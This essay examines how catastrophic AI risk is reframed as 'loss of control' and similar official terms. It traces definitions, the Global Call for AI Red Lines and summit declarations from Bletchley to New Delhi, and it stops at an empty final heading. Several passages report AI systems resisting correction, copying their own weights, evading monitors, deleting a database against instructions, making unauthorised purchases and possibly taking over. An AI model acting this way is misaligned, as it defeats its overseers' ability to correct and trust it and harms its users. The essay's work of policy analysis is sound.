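# Rewording catastrophic AI risk in security, consumer-protection and rights language to win official recognition

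## What the original concern says and why officials reword it

Some AI researchers, company heads and campaigners believe that advanced artificial intelligence could kill all or nearly all humans (the extinction claim). Since 2023, many of them have presented this claim to governments in terms governments already use, such as loss of control, national security, critical infrastructure, consumer protection, human rights and whistleblower protection. Translation here means restating a concern in an institution's own vocabulary so that the institution can act on it. Some translations keep most of the original concern and others keep very little, and telling which requires knowing what the concern contains.

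### Misalignment and resistance to correction

The extinction claim starts from misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend. Developers train a modern model by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully predict what it will learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes two ways misalignment can arise. Developers may reward a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made models better at convincing those evaluators but no better at giving correct answers. A model may also learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old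 spot.

An agent that walks to the wrong corner of a game harms nobody, but the worry is that a far more capable system could resist when its makers notice a mistake and try to correct it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) sets out the reasoning, which researchers call instrumental convergence. Whatever a system's goal is, it will achieve less of that goal if someone switches it off, and more with extra resources and freedom to act. A system that plans well enough towards almost any goal therefore has a reason to preserve itself, acquire resources and resist interference. The argument does not depend on the system being malicious or conscious.

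In a briefing for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British body that supports parliaments abroad, Alex Read quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. People ask a future AI system to cure cancer as fast as possible, and within weeks it has given tumours to every living person, because that is the quickest way to test drugs. The system would have a reason to get round anyone who tried to stop the trials, because they would be delaying the cure.

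Getting from misalignment to extinction takes further steps. The *International AI Safety Report* lists three conditions for a severe loss of control: a system must have the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Misalignment supplies only the propensity. Uuk and colleagues point out that a misaligned system might still stay under control if safeguards were good enough. So anyone arguing that misalignment would lead to extinction has to show that the safeguards would fail too, and that what the system then did would be incompatible with human survival.

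Experts dispute these steps. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some think extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In 2023, Read collected some dismissals of the risk. François Chollet, then at Google, said no existing technique could produce an extinction risk, even at much larger scale. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said it was premature to discuss making AI safe before anyone had a design for even "dog-level AI". The technology has changed a great deal since they made these comments.

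### The 2023 extinction statement

The best-known wording of the claim is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The signatories gave the statement weight. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the people who wrote the standard AI textbook. Meta's leaders did not sign. Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signatories at the launch. The organisers explain in the preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk* that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to show how many experts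 shared that concern.

People who disagree about nearly everything else can easily sign a sentence this short. But its drafters left out any mechanism, date or policy, and did not say who should do the work.

### Five elements of the concern

The fuller argument behind the statement has five elements, and a translation can keep or lose each of them separately.

1. The AI itself is the source of the harm. In Russell's cancer story the people giving the instructions want something good. A terrorist who uses a chatbot to help make a pathogen is a different case, because there the intent to harm is human.
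2. Everyone could be harmed. In another of Russell's stories a machine reverses the acidification of the oceans with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. People suffocate in every country, including those that never built or bought an AI system.
3. The harm cannot be undone. Spain and Portugal lost power in 2025 and got it back. Control over an AI system may not come back, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) treats the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" recovery as the critical one. Humanity might survive the second case and still find itself marginalised indefinitely.
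4. It may begin before release. In one laboratory study that the *International AI Safety Report* describes, a model copied to new servers what the researchers had presented as its own code and weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If a much more capable system did this inside a company, a rule that applied only from the day of sale would come too late.
5. No known method reliably prevents it. When a car has faulty brakes, a regulator can order the maker to fit working ones. The *International AI Safety Report* calls alignment an open scientific problem, and notes that early attempts to stop models from evading oversight have reduced the behaviour without eliminating it. Penalising it can even teach a model to evade the monitor.

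A law against AI-assisted bioweapons, for instance, deals with mass death but puts a human culprit where the AI system stood.

### What officials need before they can act

A government department usually needs a legal mandate, a clear responsibility, a harm it can measure and a remedy it can apply. The bare extinction claim supplies none of these. British emergency planning illustrates the difficulty. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials score the likelihood of most sudden emergencies over five years and of malicious ones over two, and they score impact from 1 to 5. They plan for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which by definition excludes "highly unlikely extremes".

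Extinction fits this method badly because experts do not agree on how likely it is, and the impact scale stops at 5, a score that officials already give to a failure of the water supply. An official who sides with the sceptics would also exclude the scenario as too extreme before scoring it. The guide instead treats AI as a "chronic" risk, a slow pressure like climate change or antimicrobial resistance, and the government uses a separate method for chronic risks.

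Whether a department is responsible for a risk matters as much as whether the risk can be measured. In the UK, a lead department plans for each risk in the National Security Risk Assessment. In February 2026 the minister Dan Jarvis was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next public register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. He replied in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the science department's own AI risk register already included them. So at least part of the concern had a department responsible for it, under the name "loss of control".

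In Washington, the concern lacked a proposed remedy. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus and hath discuss some 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus, who had helped draft the extinction statement, held with congressional staff in May and June 2023. Orpheus had expected ridicule but met little. Many staffers were worried about extinction but had no plans to work on it. Many asked for draft legislation, which Orpheus had not brought. About one office in ten was thinking of introducing a bill or joining someone else's.

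Legislators also cannot settle the dispute among experts. Hodan Omaar, in a statement to the US Senate for the think tank ITIF, argued that policymakers cannot know which group of experts is right about the future and must deal with the possible risks anyway. A milder term helps because a ministry can prepare for "loss of control" without deciding whether humanity might die out.

The word "extinction" may not be the obstacle. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by the campaign group ControlAI, reports that one in three of the lawmakers it met gave public support to a campaign naming extinction risk, once the group made a clear request. The tally is the group's own, and a lawmaker risks less by backing a campaign than by sponsoring a bill. But LaCasse (2026) relays a report from September 2026 that three US senators from both parties were negotiating an AI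 safety bill, largely because an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about extinction. Explicit warnings can evidently prompt legislators to start work on a bill.

### How a frame changes the remedy

Communication scholars explain why wording matters through the idea of framing, which *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient. Framing can be used to define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. Entman's example is American news in the cold war, which presented a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the wrong and US support for the other side as the remedy.

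Wording can have a large effect on choices. Entman recounts an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on a hypothetical disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described a programme as saving 200 lives, 72 percent of participants chose it over a gamble, compared with 22 percent when they described the same programme as leaving 400 people to die. Surveys on AIDS found a similar effect for a real policy. Most Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and most supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

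Entman's four functions make it easy to see what happens to AI risk under different descriptions.

| Frame | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Everyone could die | Companies build systems that nobody can reliably control | A few firms are gambling with everyone's lives | Stop or cap development until someone proves it safe |
| National security | An enemy gains a dangerous capability | Hostile states and poor security | The enemy is to blame | Guard the technology and stay ahead |
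| Consumer protection | Buyers get a defective or deceptive product | A careless or dishonest seller | The seller broke a duty to customers | Warnings, compensation and fines |

The remedies can work against each other. A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival has a reason to speed up the very development that a believer in the extinction claim wants to stop. (Scholars speak of securitisation when someone presents an issue as a threat to survival in order to justify exceptional measures.)

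Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, base their policy proposals explicitly on the risk of extinction. They propose a worldwide cap of 10^24 operations on the computation used to train any one system, roughly the scale of ChatGPT at the time. Only a single international consortium could exceed it. Below the cap, companies building the larger systems would have to show that those systems were safe before proceeding, and regulators would have a "kill switch" to halt development in an emergency. Consumer-protection reasoning would rarely lead to these measures. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) also examines how stories about AI are linked to policy, using texts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to advance faster; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present harms.

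Frames do not dictate opinions. Entman notes that a committed civil libertarian may reject mandatory testing however the pollster words the question. But once people widely accept a term, anyone who uses a different one risks losing credibility or not being understood. Advocates who help establish an official phrase may later find it difficult to switch to other wording.

### Degrees of uptake

Uptake is the appearance of a concern in official texts, mandates, budgets or enforceable duties. These forms differ greatly, and a mention is the weakest. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen (2023), president of the European Commission, read the extinction statement aloud to the European Parliament. Later in the same speech she announced that AI start-ups could train their models on Europe's public supercomputers. Neither the speech nor the Bletchley Declaration, which governments adopted at the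 first AI safety summit that November, was binding.

The next level is a mandate, which gives an official body the job of dealing with the risk. The British science department's register comes close to this. A budget ranks higher, as when a government pays staff to test models for dangerous behaviour. The highest level is an enforceable duty. The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Uuk and colleagues note that the code of practice detailing this duty lists loss of control as one of four risks to assess.

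A higher rung on this ladder does not necessarily mean that more of the original concern has been kept. Von der Leyen quoted the extinction claim in full but required nothing of anyone, while a legislature can write a binding duty that covers only one or two of the five elements.

### Four views of translation

People who accept the claim that AI could cause human extinction often fear that rewording it weakens it. In Orpheus's meetings with congressional staff, loss of control and superintelligence were part of a longer list of dangers and rarely the main point. Orpheus would emphasise them more if starting again, and says the culture among AI policy advocates discouraged people from stating their beliefs directly. Miotti and Wasil would consider it a failure if governments endorsed voluntary measures that did not address extinction.

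Uuk and colleagues make the best case for the opposite view, that translation turns a vague fear into something researchers can test. They broke loss of control down into eight properties, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and rated the quality of 19 studies that had looked for them. Their overall verdict is "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not a probability. The findings on individual properties are more informative. Evidence for deception was the broadest, the two studies on self-replication pointed in opposite directions, and the evidence on balance weighed against models understanding their own situation. Testing a bare extinction claim could not have produced these mixed results.

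Uuk and colleagues warn that realistic tests for the most dangerous properties may require experiments that no responsible researcher would run. A regulator who demands the same standard of proof for every risk will then rank catastrophic AI risk low, however great the danger is. Uuk and colleagues' studies also cover only systems available up to mid-2025, which are well behind those of late 2026.

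A third complaint is that industry ends up choosing the rules. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs one version, in which talk of existential risk lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they call for self-regulation. The paper replies that executives are prominent but far from alone in the debate, and that companies also ask to regulate themselves in many markets where extinction is not at issue. This defends the claim that AI could cause extinction better than it defends rewording that claim. Miotti and Wasil, who accept the claim, object to "responsible scaling policies", in which AI companies promise to test their models for dangerous abilities as they build larger ones. The phrase sounds like an answer to the concern, but under the 2023 versions each company decided how much risk was acceptable and could drop its promises if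 it thought a competitor dangerous.

Sceptics of the extinction claim see rewording as a way to get speculation into law unnoticed. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, often built on loose comparisons between machines and human minds. They argue that such claims now shape policy and draw attention from present problems such as the market power of large technology companies and the policing of vulnerable groups. Their literature search ended in September 2024, so it missed the laboratory experiments published since. Whatever those experiments show, a legislator who votes for a duty to assess "loss of control" may not realise that some of its sponsors have human extinction in mind. Von der Leyen's speech, one of the review's main examples of such claims influencing policy, is weaker evidence,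 because she named extinction openly and then offered AI developers more computing power.

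## Loss of control as a substitute for extinction

The fear that people might lose control of intelligent machines is much older than the 2023 extinction statement. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it in the early days of computing. "Loss of control" as a fixed term is more recent. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works on advanced AI for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and found that most never used the phrase. By then the phrase was already in a Californian law, a European code of practice and a bill before the US Senate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* now has a separate section on assessing this risk.

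These texts and the researchers behind them define "loss of control" in different ways, so how much of the extinction claim the term includes depends on which definition an official has in mind.

### Competing definitions

All the definitions describe people becoming unable to direct, correct or stop an AI system, but they differ on how serious the failure has to be and whether people could recover from it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defined loss of control as general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues noticed that this wording left it unclear whether a very difficult recovery would count. The 2026 edition includes such cases by requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible", so the loss need not be irreversible. Both editions mention extinction as a possible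 outcome, but neither makes it part of the definition.

The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act has a less demanding definition. It covers the risk that people lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", even if they could later regain it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces the full wording, which also lists possible origins of the risk, including deception, self-replication and power-seeking.

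Read literally, the European definition already covers everyday failures. Stix and colleagues cite a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after being told to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites for a person, which bought something when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Neither user could reliably direct the system, though neither had to struggle to regain control. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant to include such cases, because the code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the European market and be able to spread widely.

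The Senate bill, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is broader still. Its definition includes any system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended, which, read literally, would cover a shopping chatbot that gives medical advice. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public information might reveal loss-of-control incidents, called loss of control "poorly defined to date". The study accepts that a chatbot getting round one of its guardrails is technically a loss-of-control incident.

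Part of the appeal of "loss of control" may be that officials already know the term from other industries. Aviation authorities use it for an aircraft that leaves its intended flight path, and nuclear regulators use it both for a runaway chain reaction and for missing radioactive material. An official can therefore treat loss of control over AI as one more engineering problem. An important difference is that an aircraft does not try to stop the pilot from recovering. Stix and colleagues found that other industries had not yet had to deal with a system that itself drives the loss of control.

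### Misalignment, accident and takeover

Misalignment concerns a system's aims, while loss of control concerns what people can still do about the system. Either can occur without the other. Safeguards may keep a misaligned model under control, and an aligned model could escape control because somebody told it to. That person might act out of malice or, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests, because they have grown attached to AI systems and come to think it wrong to restrict them. Stix and colleagues add "pure malfunctions", which are unrelated to a system's aims and could still happen if researchers solved alignment.

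*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* calls a loss of control "accidental" when it has structural causes, for instance when many AI systems interact too fast for anyone to intervene. In most ordinary accidents, by contrast, operators can still stop the machine. The loss is "adversarial" when an AI system deliberately undermines human control. The two kinds call for different responses, so a ministry that prepares for "loss of control" without specifying which kind may prepare for the wrong one. Automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, can end an accidental loss by disconnecting the systems from each other. An adversarial system adapts, so governments would need a planned series of increasingly harsh steps, ending if necessary with shutting down the power supply.

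A takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power over people, is an extreme loss of control. But a system might escape its operators without being able to rule anyone, and a takeover might leave people alive. Misalignment, loss of control, takeover and extinction can therefore form a sequence in which each step makes the next possible but not certain, and a campaign against loss of control targets a step in the middle.

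### Degrees of severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues tried to clarify the term "loss of control" by examining the detailed scenarios researchers describe. In the 130 works they found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four leading definitions. Only 12 were specific enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They plotted these 12 by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). They then proposed three degrees of loss of control.

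- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. The deleted database belongs here.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. In one scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl before people manage to take the machines offline.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as when humanity becomes extinct.

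A loss of about $1.4 billion separates a Deviation from Bounded loss of control. Stix and colleagues adapted this figure from a threshold the US government used in 2011 to identify national-level events. Eight of the 12 scenarios were Bounded and four were Strict, and even the cheapest would cost around $30 billion. Stix and colleagues concluded that minor failures are not really loss of control, and reserve the term for the Bounded and Strict degrees.

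They reached that conclusion partly because they had selected works about the implications of future AI progress, whose authors had little reason to write about a lost database.

The graph's two axes also plot the same figure, because Stix and colleagues could not put a separate dollar value on persistence. They converted each dollar figure to a score with the formula 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴). A loss of $550 trillion, the largest on the graph, scores 100, and a loss of $1.4 billion scores 62, although the first is nearly 400,000 times as large. Two disasters that each cost a trillion dollars would sit at the same point, with a score of about 81 on each axis, even if people recovered from one within ten years and never regained control after the other. The measurements therefore miss the distinction between recoverable and permanent losses that appears in the verbal definitions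 of the three degrees.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, grades loss of control by warning levels from 0 to 5 in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. Level 5 means that corrective measures have failed, harm is occurring at scale and few options for containment remain. Level 5 would cover both extinction and disasters that most people survive.

Grading loss of control by severity still helps, because an official who hears the term can at least ask how bad it is. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the same study, warns that confusing the degrees of severity risks "overreaction to minor failures and under-preparation for serious crises".

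### Losing control without an AI gaining it

Most of these definitions assume that a machine escapes its operators' control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) instead define control as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Commanding a particular machine is only one way to achieve those goals. The researchers point out that a farmer who has a good harvest but cannot cook will still go hungry.

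On their account, control has four requirements. People must be able to set and change goals, and they need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. They also need enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs their plans. Where a task is divided up, the goals of the parts must fit the goal of the whole.

AI can damage any of these without taking power. Courts are one of the examples. AI makes fake evidence easy to produce, but checking it is still hard, so judges may eventually be unable to handle the volume, and the courts would lose control of their own work even though no AI system had taken it over.

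Control is also relative to a person or group and to a level of goals. Chin and colleagues give the example of the *Titanic*. If only four compartments had flooded, the crew would have lost control of those compartments but probably still reached New York. A fifth also flooded, and the ship sank.

This account captures a danger that definitions based on escape tend to miss. But Chin and colleagues stretch the term far enough to include missed trains and lost elections, and they describe such losses of control as commonplace. That category is too wide for any emergency planner to use. They accept that humanity as a whole might irreversibly lose control, including the ability to decide what it wants. But anyone using their definition to convey the extinction claim would have to specify that humanity is what loses control, that survival is the goal and that recovery is impossible.

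### Why the Global Call for AI Red Lines omitted extinction

The clearest evidence that campaigners chose this vocabulary deliberately comes from the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Three organisations launched it at the United Nations on 22 September 2025: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI systems must never do or be used for. The launch announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025), lists more than 200 individual signatories, including nine former heads of state or ministers and ten Nobel laureates.

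Several of them, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, had also signed the 2023 extinction statement. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* does not contain the word "extinction". It lists dangers ranging from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment, then warns that "meaningful human control" will become increasingly difficult to exert.

Some supporters were disappointed that the team had left out "extinction". One of the organisers explained in an online discussion that the team had hesitated over the word for a long time and had omitted it on purpose, because it would have kept most heads of state and organisations from signing. Losing meaningful human control comes before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction, so signatories could agree on it without agreeing about what would follow. Advisers and early signatories had also told the team that policymakers and the public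 found loss of control more concrete.

This is much better evidence of the motive than of the need. The organiser gave no count of refusals, and another participant asked whether the word had caused a specific problem or was just generally off-putting. The substitute may be easier to sign, but the claim about concreteness is also doubtful. The Institute for Security and Technology finds that people in AI policy often regard loss of control as speculative and close to science fiction. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports no clear consensus on which capabilities could cause it or what the best warning signs would be, so it is not yet much easier to measure than extinction.

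Several participants in the discussion defended the omission. One wrote that regulators who knew something about extinction risk often became more sceptical, because experts disagreed about its probability, timing and definition. Another preferred to talk about disempowerment, because extinction is only a possible result of it and invites jokes about science fiction. A third argued that AI systems might take over without killing anyone, while people enjoyed enough prosperity not to object until it was too late. If so, "loss of control" is more than a euphemism for extinction, because it would be worth preventing even if nobody died.

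The most serious criticism concerned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A critic doubted that bans on specific behaviours would restrain a system that surpassed people as people surpass animals. Leaving superintelligence out of the examples might also reinforce the impression that serious people do not discuss it. The organisers replied that they wanted to stop its precursors and had proposed a red line on self-improvement for that reason. A commenter questioned whether that red line would work. AI companies already use AI in their research, and a person who approved the AI's decisions without scrutiny might barely slow it down. The commenter suggested limiting measured capability instead.

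Another participant thought some of the proposed lines were too broad. A ban on self-replication might catch evolutionary algorithms, ordinary programs that copy and vary candidate solutions, and a ban on systems that cannot be stopped might catch industrial controllers designed to run permanently. The answer was that people can stop any present-day system with a few commands or by cutting the power.

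The proposed lines keep more of the original concern than the wording of the call does. One would ban developing an AI system that people cannot immediately shut down once they lose meaningful control of it. Another would ban developing or deploying systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without a person's explicit permission. Because both cover development, they would apply before release. But the campaign offers them only as examples and does not endorse any specific red line.

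Since the launch, the organisers have held six workshops and talked to diplomats from more than twenty countries. They report that the same six topics came up every time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. All six deserve attention, but a diplomat could make progress on five of them without addressing the possibility of human extinction.

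### Three hard cases

Three imaginary cases show how much the definitions differ. In the first, an AI agent leaves its test environment and does little damage before its operators switch it off. In the second, a country's banks, hospitals and power stations depend so heavily on one AI system that nobody dares to turn it off. In the third, an AI system takes over and kills everyone.

| Definition | Escaped agent | System nobody dares switch off | Takeover that kills everyone |
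|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | Set aside as "passive" loss | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Yes, if read literally | Arguably | Yes |
| Stix and colleagues | No, only a Deviation | Outside the study's scope | Yes, as Strict loss |
| *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* | No | Yes, as accidental loss | Yes |
| Chin and colleagues | Yes, for the operators | Yes, if people can no longer change course | Yes |

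The second case, prolonged overdependence, causes the most trouble. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* takes its definition word for word from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and counts it as loss of control. The report limits its section to "active" loss, in which AI systems undermine control, and discusses overreliance partly under human autonomy. The same definition leads to opposite answers about whether overdependence counts. Under the European code, the question is whether people have lost the "ability" to shut a system down if they still have an off switch but depend on the system too heavily to use it. On Stix and colleagues' graph, the case would not appear until something went wrong, because dependence on a system that works well does no damage and may even make a country richer.

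Every definition in the table covers the third case, so a person who believes the extinction claim can endorse any of them, but none requires anything so extreme. A broad term wins agreement because people who worry about unreliable software, dependence or human extinction can all support the same text without having to discuss how likely extinction is.

The substitution becomes a problem when someone has to act on the new wording. A company with a duty to address loss of control can build a stronger test environment, and a health ministry can make hospitals keep manual back-ups. Both measures are sensible, but neither would do much against a system capable of defeating everyone who tried to stop it. If agents escape often and engineers always catch them, officials may also be misled into thinking that people are good at regaining control. Stix and colleagues, however, see some such incidents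 as possible "canaries in the coal mine".

Of the five elements of the original concern, the definitions best preserve the AI system as the source of harm, although in the second case much of the responsibility lies with the people who came to depend on it. None of the five definitions requires harm to everyone, and irreversibility is at most one possibility among others. The phrase "loss of control" also slightly undercuts the fifth element, that nobody knows how to control a sufficiently capable system, because people can only lose control they already have.

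A drafter could restore the missing scale and permanence by specifying the degree of loss of control, for example by calling it "strict". But Stix and colleagues' main example of strict loss of control is human extinction, so if a signatory asked what "strict" meant, the answer would raise the subject that the organisers of the Global Call had tried to avoid.

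## How summit declarations have worded the risk since 2023

Since 2023, governments have described the dangers of advanced AI in joint declarations, most of them agreed at international AI summits. These descriptions became more precise between the first summit and the second, nearly disappeared at the third and fourth, and returned in autumn 2026. None of the declarations is legally binding.

### Bletchley and Seoul

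The first summit took place at Bletchley Park in England, five months after the extinction statement. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. They agreed that substantial risks might arise from intentional misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They also saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

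The wording clearly includes the first of the five elements, that the AI itself is the source of harm, although "issues of control" is a very mild name for it. The other four are less clear or missing. "Catastrophic" suggests great scale without saying that everyone could be harmed. The countries wanted safety considered "across the AI lifecycle", which includes the time before release. They admitted that the capabilities of the most advanced models "are not fully understood", which is weaker than saying that nobody knows how to keep such models under control. They did not mention that the harm might be irreversible. They went on to express special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, where the usual fear is of a human attacker.

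The declaration committed the countries to little beyond more research and another meeting. The summit did, however, commission the *International AI Safety Report*.

At the second summit, the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China, Brazil and Ireland were on the Bletchley list of countries but not on the Seoul list, while Mexico and New Zealand were new. The statement gives no reason for the absences.

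The ministers wrote "severe" where the Bletchley Declaration had "catastrophic", but they were much more specific about what might go wrong. They recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". Their examples were getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, and replicating or adapting without explicit human permission. They also used the word "misalignment". "Propensity" puts the source of the danger in the model, whoever is using it, so the phrase cannot refer only to misuse by criminals and terrorists.

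The calmer text is better on the first element, because researchers can test for deception or replication but not for "issues of control". It is worse on scale, because "severe" could describe the loss of a city or of a species.

The Seoul text is inconsistent about timing. The ministers wanted to know when the "design" and "development" of a model would become dangerous, which would include the period before release. But when they described their own role in managing risks, they referred to "commercially or publicly available" models, which might exclude a model that a company used only inside its own laboratories. They also recommended "appropriate safeguards", such as meaningful human oversight, without asking whether these would work on a model that was good at evading oversight.

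### What became of the shared thresholds

The Seoul ministers also made an unusually concrete promise to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced. Their "ambition" was to develop proposals for consideration before the next summit, less than nine months away. A usable threshold would have to specify a capability, a way of measuring it, and what a company or government must do once a model reaches it. The ministers named some capabilities at Seoul and left the rest for later.

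No summit declaration since then contains such a threshold. The idea came up again in September 2026 in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Norway and Finland led. The leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed it. They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", but did not specify the thresholds. Seven weeks later, a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that it contains no shared risk limits.

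Officials may have drafted unpublished proposals, but none reached a declaration in two and a half years. Legislators in California and the European Union have meanwhile written their own thresholds, but each binds companies under that jurisdiction's law and does not commit any other country.

### Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026

The summit's name changed from "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley to "AI Action Summit" in Paris in February 2025, and the content of its declaration changed too. The text for adoption in Paris, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Council of the EU, 2025), contains none of the five elements in recognisable form. DW (2025) quotes its call for AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", a phrase that doesn't specify what AI should be safe from. In the university lecture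 slides *Paris AI Summit summary*, Knott found nothing concrete in the statement about AI risks and no mention of the *International AI Safety Report* commissioned at Bletchley.

The hosts of the Paris summit had little interest in catastrophic risk. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* by RUSI, a British defence think tank, speakers from the opening address onwards told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Speakers on security threats and companies' safety frameworks had to present in hotels around the city. In the main hall, Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, who had read out the extinction statement in 2023, announced a €200 billion fund.

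Dozens of countries, including China, signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused for nearly opposite reasons. The US vice president, JD Vance, warned at the summit against "excessive regulation". Knott quotes the British government's complaint that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill report in *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* that British officials also said they would sign only what was in the national interest. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests that Britain may have wanted to defend what Bletchley had begun. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, similarly complained that the statement ignored the consensus reached at Bletchley.

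The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi went further in the same direction and does not use the words "risk" or "safety". One of its sentences has a close counterpart in the 2023 Bletchley declaration. At Bletchley, governments affirmed that deepening their understanding of "these potential risks and of actions to address them is especially urgent". In New Delhi, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The later sentence replaces "risks" with "security aspects" and "especially urgent" with "important", and it omits any mention of actions.

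"Security aspects" is vague enough to include hackers stealing a company's data. The remedies the signatories recognised were "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that "enable innovation". The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a few pages. None of the five elements remains in this text either.

The organisers had settled on this wording before the summit opened. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that it circulated on 10 February, has the sentence about security aspects exactly as it appears in the final version. India later delayed the release by a day to collect more signatures without changing that sentence, so any softening to win wider support happened in earlier drafts.

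The final list of signatories to the declaration has 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The United States signed, although the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said at the same summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI". Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises" in an AFP story published by Free Malaysia Today as *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). Kak took the wide support, especially from the United States, as a sign that the AI industry approved of the agenda.

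The declaration's signatories mostly "take note of" or "recognize" voluntary platforms, and no government commits to restricting anything. TIME reports that the companies' "frontier AI commitments" announced at the summit did not overtly mention earlier summits' attempts to coordinate action on AI risk, and emphasised sharing data on how people use AI. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

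### The Paris Call of November 2026

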